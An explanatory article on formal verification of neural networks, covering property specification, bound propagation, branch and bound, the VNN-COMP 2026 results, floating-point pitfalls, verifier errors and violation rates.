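# Formal verification of neural networks: worst-case proofs and the share of inputs that fail

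## Networks as functions and requirements as formulas

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to determine whether a trained network meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the finite list of inputs that were run. Engineers want such proofs mostly where a rare error could do serious harm, as in aircraft controllers. Security researchers want them because a tiny, deliberate alteration to an input can change the network's output.

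Most work in the field is worst-case verification, which checks whether any input breaks the requirement. A smaller branch, quantitative verification, measures how many inputs break it. Both first require treating the network as a mathematical function and writing the requirement as a logical formula.

### The network as a fixed function

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and produces another list of numbers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In verification research that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

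ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Positive totals pass through unchanged and negative totals become 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the whole step for layer i as

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ · Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

Here Vᵢ₋₁ is the list of values from the preceding layer, Wᵢ is the table of weights and Bᵢ is the list of biases. Many networks leave the ReLU off the last layer, so that their outputs can be negative.

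*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and one output. For the input (1, 0), the first weighted sums are 5 and −1. ReLU keeps the 5 and turns the −1 into 0. The final weighted sum, −5, is the network's output.

Training sets a network's weights and biases. Once it ends, they are constants, and the network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors, just as f(x) = 3x + 2 is a function. No programmer chose these constants, and a person can learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour by reading them. But they determine that behaviour completely, which makes a proof possible in principle.

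ReLU also makes verification difficult. Each neuron is either active (the total is positive and passes through) or inactive (the output is 0), so n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Without ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and checking a requirement would be easy.

A classifier has one output for each class, and its answer is usually the class with the largest output. In the aircraft networks described below, the answer is instead the class with the smallest output.

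### A query for a bad input

An input-output property is a requirement on a network that mentions only its inputs and the outputs it gives for them. It has two parts. The precondition P picks out the inputs under consideration, and the postcondition Q constrains the outputs. Marzari and colleagues define the verification problem as a single query:

Is there an x such that P(x) and Q(f(x))?

In practice, Q nearly always describes the behaviour people don't want. Suppose the requirement on Marzari and colleagues' small network is that the output is at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This requirement holds exactly when no such input gives an output below 0, so they set Q to "the output is below 0" and look for an input that makes Q true. The input (1, 0) does, since it gives −5.

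An input that satisfies P and gives a bad output is a counterexample. The verdicts take their names from logic, where a formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Here the formula describes a counterexample, so "satisfiable" (SAT) means that one exists and the network violates the requirement, which confuses newcomers. "Unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that there is no counterexample and the requirement is proved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's annual competition, follow the same convention in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where they treat each specification as a definition of counterexamples.

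Verification tools turn a claim about all inputs into a search for one counterexample partly for practical reasons. Solvers for logical formulas already search for satisfying assignments, and anyone can check the one they find by running the network on it and seeing the bad output. A proof that no counterexample exists takes more work to produce and to check.

Two networks small enough to check by hand show the convention at work. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a single ReLU neuron:

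- the narrow network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)
- the wide network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For both, the precondition is the unit square (0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1), and the requirement is that the output is 0. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the bad outputs are the positive ones, and Q is y > 0.

At the corner (1, 1), the narrow network outputs 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the wide network outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The required output is 0, so this point is a counterexample for both networks, and both queries are satisfiable. The input (0.5, 0.6) is a counterexample only for the wide network, which outputs 0.1, while the narrow network outputs ReLU(−0.8) = 0. The two networks get the same verdict even though they fail on very different shares of the square.

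### Local robustness

The property that researchers check most often concerns small changes to one input. Take an image classifier f, a particular image x⁰, and the class c that f assigns to it. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Local robustness is the property that no change within the budget alters the classification. As a query for a counterexample x, it reads:

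- P(x): |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i
- Q(f(x)): fⱼ(x) ≥ fc(x) for at least one class j other than c

Q is a list of alternatives joined by "or" because the attacker succeeds with any wrong class. Q uses ≥, so a tie between c and another class counts as a failure.

In one VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, the networks sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so there are 3,072 inputs. The benchmark sets ε to 1/255, where 255 is the number of steps between the darkest and brightest value of a colour. P consists of 6,144 inequalities, and Q has nine alternatives. To a person, many of the changed images in P would look identical to the original.

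A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so each image needs its own query. The result also depends on the budget. Katz and colleagues tested one aircraft network at five arbitrary input points, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. At one of those points, they found a counterexample for a budget of 0.05 but proved robustness for 0.025. The definition does not require the label to be correct, so a network that gives the same wrong label across the whole neighbourhood is locally robust there.

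When a network's inputs are bits, the change to an input should be measured by the number of bits that differ, not by a distance between real numbers. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, let the attacker flip at most k bits of the original input. Their formula is true when the original and changed inputs differ in at most k positions and the network gives them different outputs.

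### Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks

Individual pixels have no meaning, so robustness formulas can only express closeness to a known image. When the inputs are physical quantities, people can write more meaningful requirements. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It turns sensor readings about the aircraft and a nearby intruder into one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

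Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks, and a set of 45 networks took less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that simulations, however many are run, cannot show that a network has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

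Seven quantities describe an encounter. The developers split two of them into fixed values, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), and trained one network for each combination, which makes 45. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, in radians
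- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The chosen advisory is the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 2 is about an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft, where a turn looks pointless. In that situation "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option. The query for a counterexample is:

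- P: ρ ≥ 55,947.691 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60
- Q: the score for clear of conflict is at least as high as each of the other four scores

The distance is about 17 kilometres, and the two speeds are about 349 and 18 metres per second. The two angles are free. This time Q is a list of conditions joined by "and", because "clear of conflict" is the worst option only if it scores at least as high as all four alternatives. The requirement is quite weak, since a network could meet it and still order a turn every time if some other advisory scored worse than "clear of conflict".

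They checked the property on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict, proving it for one and finding counterexamples for the other 35. They judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, sometimes even when the intruder is distant. Any fault therefore lay in the written requirement. Property 8 limits what one network may advise when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Its counterexample was an input on which the network and the lookup table disagreed. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The formal verdict was the same in both cases, so telling them apart required people who knew the system.

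ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers applied properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 instances.

### Properties that compare two runs

Some requirements concern how a network's answers to different inputs relate to each other, and no single run can break them. Monotonicity is an example. Database systems use networks to estimate how many records a search will return, and a larger input should produce a larger estimate. To state this for one input i, the query looks for a pair:

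- P(x, x′): xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other input j
- Q: f(x) > f(x′)

A counterexample to this property is a pair of inputs rather than a single input. Both small networks satisfy the property because raising x₁ raises the sum inside the ReLU, and the ReLU of a larger number is never smaller. So the narrow network and the wide network each violate one property and provably satisfy another. It therefore makes little sense to call a network "verified" without naming the property.

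Equal treatment can be written as a formula in the same way. Baluta and colleagues describe a network that recommends a salary for a new hire. A formula for unequal treatment would describe pairs of applicants whose records differ only in a sensitive feature, such as gender, but who get different recommendations. Baluta and colleagues instead use a formula for the pairs that receive the *same* prediction, because they want to count them, so a high count is good. Before interpreting a count of "satisfying inputs", a reader therefore has to find out whether the formula describes good or bad behaviour.

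A requirement that compares two runs of a network can be stated as a requirement on one larger network. Katz and colleagues do this by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of inputs. They used this to state global robustness, which requires that *any* two sufficiently close inputs give similar outputs. Global robustness is much harder to prove than robustness around a single input, because the number of ReLU neurons doubles and the precondition no longer confines the search to a small neighbourhood. They could prove it only for small networks.

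### Recording properties in VNN-LIB

Researchers exchange these queries as text files in a format called VNN-LIB. The network is stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained models, so that the tool can check the same file that engineers will deploy. In VNN-LIB 1.0, a query was little more than a list of assertions. Names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs, purely by convention.

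Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was enough to start a competition, but it was loosely defined. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so different solvers came to accept incompatible variants. It also had no way to state what type of number a network used, and no exact definition of the mathematical problem behind a query. It assumed one network with one input and one output, so people who wanted to check a two-run property first had to merge two copies of the network into a new file, and the file they checked was not the one in use.

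In version 2.0 a query declares its networks before it constrains them. Here is the query for the small networks, leaving out the opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x₁ and X[1] is x₂. The first four assertions are the precondition and the last is the postcondition. All five must hold at once. The declaration fixes only the shape of the inputs and outputs, and the user names the model file when calling the solver, so one query file works for both the narrow and the wide network.

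A monotonicity query needs a second declaration:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

A complete file would also constrain both inputs to the unit square. The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same model, so the solver can reuse results about one copy for the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Version 2.0 also allows constraints on values inside the network, which go beyond strict input-output properties.

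The type `real` in these declarations treats numbers as exact, as many solvers do, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Under version 2.0, users can name a floating-point type and ask about the network as it runs, or write `real` and accept that rounding may make the verdict wrong. Roy and colleagues also give the language a formal semantics, which defines a query as the question of whether some assignment of inputs makes every assertion true. They encoded the whole standard in Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs, to confirm that its parts are consistent.

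The competition adopted version 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, though tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not support a construct.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

A better format does not help with a requirement that has no formula to begin with. "If there is a pedestrian in the picture, the output is *pedestrian*" is a perfectly clear instruction to a person, but nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as a formula over pixel values. (If someone could, there would be little need to train a network for the job.)

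People usually substitute a precondition that they *can* write. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns handwritten digits slanted sideways. It places a second network, trained to produce slanted versions of a given image, in front of the classifier, and the precondition applies to that second network's inputs. A proof then covers the images that the generating network can produce, but it does not establish whether those images match real slanted handwriting.

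Verifying a neural network is different from verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A similar proof about the code that runs a neural network could show that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but the network might still mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, because that behaviour comes from the weights.

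Software proofs share the trouble that Katz and colleagues had with property 2. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark in which AI systems write programs and prove that the programs meet a formal specification. In 80 of the benchmark's 161 entries, the reference specification was arguably wrong.

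## Proofs and counterexamples: how worst-case verdicts are reached

A single counterexample shows that a network violates a requirement. To prove that no counterexample exists, a verifier has to rule out infinitely many inputs at once, which it does by calculating bounds on the network's output that hold for all of them.

A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict when given enough time. The fastest methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown". Modern tools start with a fast method and spend more time only where it fails.

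One small network is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The precondition is again the unit square. The requirement is that the output y is at most 1.5, so Q is y > 1.5. A program has to prove by calculation that the requirement holds, but a person can see it directly. Only one of the two differences can be positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1.

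### Interval bounds

The simplest calculation replaces every number in the network with a range. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the result is "unknown". No input gives 2, because both neurons would have to output 1 at once. The first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when the values are reversed. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats the neurons as independent. But the calculated range always contains the true one, so a single pass would have proved a requirement of "at most 2.5".

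In deep networks the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, measured it for an older benchmark of handwritten-digit classifiers, using the margin, which is the correct class's score minus its closest rival's. In 16 instances, the interval bound was below the smallest margin they found by sampling, and the gap was at least 200,000 times that margin.

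### Linear relaxation: the triangle

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. Let z be a neuron's weighted sum, let a = ReLU(z), and suppose interval arithmetic has shown that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and a = z. If u is at most 0, then a = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, for which l is negative and u is positive. For these, a linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it:

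- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The first two inequalities come from the two linear pieces of the ReLU. The third comes from the straight line joining the ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the third inequality becomes a ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

By luck, the inputs cancel, the bound is exact, and the requirement is proved. The bound is not exact for w = ReLU(z + 0.2) − ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 1. Here w is never negative, because raising the sum never lowers a ReLU's output. But at z = −0.2 the triangles allow the first neuron to output 0 and the second to output 0.4, so the relaxation only shows that w ≥ −0.4. Troxell and colleagues build test networks from many pairs like this because relaxations handle them so poorly.

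A solver for linear inequalities can handle all the triangles in a network together, but this is slow when there are many neurons. The fastest tools use linear bound propagation. They keep one line above each unstable neuron's graph and one line below it, then substitute backwards through the layers until they have a bound on the output in terms of the inputs. Because this bound is linear, its extreme value over a box of inputs is trivial to compute.

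Any line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, so a tool can choose the slopes. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the winner of their 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as it can. A poor choice of α loosens the bound but can't produce a false proof, because the bound is sound for every α in this range.

### Branch and bound

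When the bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the first example, the natural split is on which neuron is active:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0. Then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, the first neuron outputs 0. Then y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover the whole square, so the output is at most 1.5. A split also works for the second example. If z ≥ 0, then w = 0.2. If z < 0, then w = ReLU(z + 0.2), which is at least 0.

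This is branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and calculate a lower bound on how far its outputs stay from the bad ones.
3. If the bound is positive, the problem is proved, so drop it.
4. Otherwise choose a neuron and add two new problems to the queue, one in which its weighted sum is at least 0 and one in which it is negative.
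5. Repeat. If the queue becomes empty, the requirement is proved.

Once a case fixes every neuron, the network is a linear function, which a solver can check exactly. The method is therefore complete, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so a manageable running time depends on closing most branches early.

In step 4, fixing one neuron does not automatically narrow the ranges of the others. In the case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, a program that works out the second neuron's range from the unit square alone still finds that the neuron's output could be 1. The program also has to use the condition that defines the case. *Closing the Loop*, a 2026 paper on networks that control physical systems, describes the usual solution, the β-CROWN method, which adds the condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier β. For an upper bound on y, this means adding β(x₁ − x₂). The added term cannot lower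 the expression for inputs inside the case, so the bound stays valid. The bound was loose because of inputs outside the case, and the term lowers the expression for those.

A verifier can also split the input space. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0.5 lowers the interval bound from 2 to 1.5 in each half, which is just enough. Splitting each half again at x₂ = 0.5 lowers it to 1. The same kind of splitting can measure what share of the inputs fail. Input splitting works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but for a photograph with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

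Researchers are still finding ways to visit fewer cases. Ren and colleagues found that the bound nearly always improves with each further split. On four of the five networks they studied, it never got worse along more than 97% of the branches, compared with 72% on the fifth. Their tool therefore splits several neurons at once, skipping the intermediate cases, and then searches for the point at which the bound turns positive. Over 500 instances, this cut the average time by 17–30%.

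### The older exact methods

Branch and bound on GPUs displaced two earlier approaches that encoded the whole network for a constraint solver. The first, Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017), extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats each neuron's weighted sum z and its output a as separate variables. It first satisfies the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs the pairs that violate a = max(0, z). It splits on a neuron only when repeated repairs have failed.

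The second approach, mixed-integer programming, gives each unstable neuron a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These inequalities force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0, so the encoding is exact. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle again. A mixed-integer solver uses this looser version to compute bounds and branches on the δ variables, so it performs its own branch and bound. α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for smaller networks.

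Checking the ACAS Xu properties has become much faster, partly because of better hardware. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances. Three tools solved them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that the decision problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, once each neuron is specified as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear function, and a solver can quickly check whether a counterexample exists with those settings. It is among the hardest problems in NP because any instance of 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be that hard, can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network.

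The puzzle is called 3-SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "q₁ or q₂ or not q₃". To turn the puzzle into a network, give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, add up the alternatives:

t = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)

If at least one alternative is true, t is at least 1 and ReLU(1 − t) is 0. If all three are false, t is 0 and ReLU(1 − t) is 1. So the output

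y₁ = 1 − (the sum of ReLU(1 − t) over all clauses)

reaches 1 only when every clause is satisfied.

Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, since they are neither true nor false. A second output deals with them. The expression xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these expressions over all the inputs. The query "is there an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0?" then has a solution exactly when the puzzle does. A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT and for everything else in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. (Counting the counterexamples is harder still.)

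This result concerns the worst case and does not imply that a given network is hard to check. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, each with up to 100 variables, built into networks in much this way, and four tools solved all of them.

How a network is written also affects verification. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still solved all of its 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 78%.

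### Searching for counterexamples with gradients

Most tools look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because a single counterexample disproves the property. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point that satisfies the precondition and calculates which small change to each input would bring the output closest to violating the property. It takes a step in that direction, moves the point back into the allowed region if it has left, and repeats.

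Suppose the requirement on the small network were "at most 0.9". At (0.6, 0.5), the gradient points towards a larger x₁ and a smaller x₂, so a search that starts there ends up in the corner (1, 0), which is a counterexample because the output is 1. At (0.5, 0.5), both weighted sums are 0. Common software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so a search that starts there never moves. This is why people restart the search from many random points. Even if every restart fails to find a counterexample, that doesn't prove the requirement holds.

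SuperSimple, one of the tools in the competition, searches for counterexamples with PGD, then attempts a proof with linear bound propagation, first in its basic form and then with adjusted slopes. It never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, against 1,982. Counterexamples are often easy to find, and most of the effort in verification goes into the proofs. The exact ratio of proofs means little, because several of the image benchmarks excluded instances that a simple bound could prove.

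### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

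A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is "holds" or "violated". A timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict costs 150 points. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. These are the results that Ladner and colleagues give for the top five tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

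| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. The organisers conclude that, as in the previous year, the best approach is linear bound propagation on GPUs combined with branch and bound.

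Surprisingly, Vibecheck finished ahead of tools in the table that research groups have developed for years. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines nearly all the methods described above. It also had no wrong verdicts, which is reassuring because an AI wrote most of the program.

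The penalty for errors is severe. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in one benchmark, but the penalties for 86 wrong or unsupported verdicts made its score negative, so it received no points for that benchmark.

The competition scores only the verdicts "holds" and "violated". NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks, but it gets no credit for doing so.

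### Network size and what the proofs cover

The networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The largest is VGGNet16, an image classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it. Some of those properties were easier to prove than the network's size suggests, because they allow only a single pixel to change, and most neurons are stable when the input region is that small.

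Relatively small networks can also be hard to verify. One benchmark has traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of which are restricted to the values +1 and −1. The tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of its 45 instances, but none proved any of the 45. In another benchmark, which uses networks trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances. The researcher who proposed that benchmark had first run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for the same networks, and 2,994 of them timed out after 1,000 seconds. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but it may take too long to be useful.

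One language benchmark, safeNLP, addresses whether chatbots recognise a user asking if they are human and whether they handle medical questions safely. The verified networks are only small classifiers with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the proof does not cover that step.

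Each precondition in the benchmark is the smallest box around the embeddings of altered versions of a sentence, where the alterations were meant to preserve its meaning. The two leading tools found that the classifier gave the right answer throughout 418 of the boxes and failed somewhere in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof does not cover paraphrases whose embeddings fall outside the box. These results do not amount to verification of a chatbot.

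The extended track, for less popular benchmarks, included some of the two-run properties that VNN-LIB 2.0 made easier to write. Its 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks all had counterexamples.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Most verifiers prove things about exact real numbers, and rounding can undo such a proof. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits. Take the network

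y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

with x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic y = x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But near 100,000,000 the 32-bit format can only represent every eighth whole number. The computer rounds x away and outputs 0 every time.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters in practice. The certifier he examined calculates a bound L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. It declares an input robust if the margin is larger than L times the perturbation budget. The certifier has been formally proven correct, and it uses exact fractions, so its own calculations contain no rounding. It also overestimates the network's sensitivity, and this overestimate might have been large enough to compensate for the rounding in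 the network.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried, but only at tiny perturbation budgets, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual budgets, his search found none for any ordinary test image.

He then considered an attacker who supplies the network. He took one of the classifiers, which reads handwritten digits, and added a bias of one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, plus a correction in the output layer to cancel it. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, adding such large numbers to small ones causes rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust at the usual budget, and for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change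 produced 204 false certificates on a set of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because the search could have missed some.

The remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within the budget, and require that much extra margin. Murray proved this method sound with a proof assistant. It rejects every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted, and it rejects few valid ones except on CIFAR-10. A proof over real numbers is not enough for a network from an unknown source, though rounding is probably a minor worry if the source is trusted.

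Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the input region. Two tools could then give opposite verdicts and both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026. The input must now satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also satisfies Q exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that answered "holds" is wrong. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but tools that answered "holds" are not marked wrong. The organisers call this a compromise, because their reference run is also a floating-point calculation.

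### Errors in the verifiers

A "holds" verdict is much harder to check than a counterexample. The competition accepts a "holds" verdict unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so errors can go unnoticed.

On the benchmark of small vision transformers (image classifiers with the same basic design as language models), a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's creators had already removed every image for which a PGD search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. ACT may be right about all 200, but it had 10 penalties on other benchmarks, and its claim lowered α,β-CROWN's score on this one to 61.5.

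SobolBox, another entrant, answers "holds" based on sampled outputs, and its developer describes those answers as unsound. It received credit for nine of them on an image-generation benchmark where no other tool proved more than eight.

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on instances with known answers, using 225 networks and input regions designed to be robust. They proved robustness mathematically for most of them and relied on a numerical check for 22 polynomial networks. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, wrongly reported a violation five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Most of the mistakes came from numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation budget was 99.9% of the largest one for which the network was robust.

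One family in this test resembles the small network at the start of the section. It has pairs of unstable neurons, arranged so that at least one neuron in each pair is always active. PyRAT proved all 14 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved six, and Marabou proved two.

Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that caused false "holds" verdicts, which are more dangerous than false alarms. They made a separate set of instances that were definitely not robust, and one popular verifier marked some of them safe. The verifier checked the alternatives in Q (one for each wrong class) in turn but reported only the last result, even when an earlier alternative had a counterexample. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

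The competition now has a similar test, for which the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN received a penalty on one of the 60 instances, and NeuralSAT on eight.

Another option is to verify the verifier itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a formal proof for the part of a tool called VERAPAK that splits the input region. The proof treats numbers as exact and the program is written in ordinary Python, so the same gap between proof and running code remains. The researchers used automated testing to compare the two.

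A more general solution is for each tool to output a proof that a small, independent program can check. The organisers of VNN-COMP have made this a long-term goal, but the 2026 rules did not require it.

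## What a yes or no leaves out

If a verifier has no bugs and makes no rounding errors, its verdict settles whether a counterexample exists. A verdict of "holds" means that the violation rate, the share of inputs satisfying the precondition that are counterexamples, is zero. If the verdict is "violated", the rate could be almost anything, because anywhere from one of those inputs to all of them could fail.

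Two networks can get the same verdict and have very different violation rates. The narrow network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), and the wide network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), should both output 0 on the unit square. Both fail at the corner (1, 1), so they get the same verdict. The narrow network fails wherever x₁ + x₂ is above 1.9, which is a triangle in the corner with two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005. The square has an area of 1, so the violation rate is 0.5%. The wide network fails everywhere above the diagonal, which is 50% of the square and a hundred times the narrow network's rate.

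More extreme cases are easy to build. The network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) fails on the whole square. If the narrow network only has to keep its output below 0.1, it fails at just one point, (1, 1), which has no area, so its violation rate is zero. The verdict is still "violated", so a violation rate of zero is slightly weaker than a proof when inputs are continuous.

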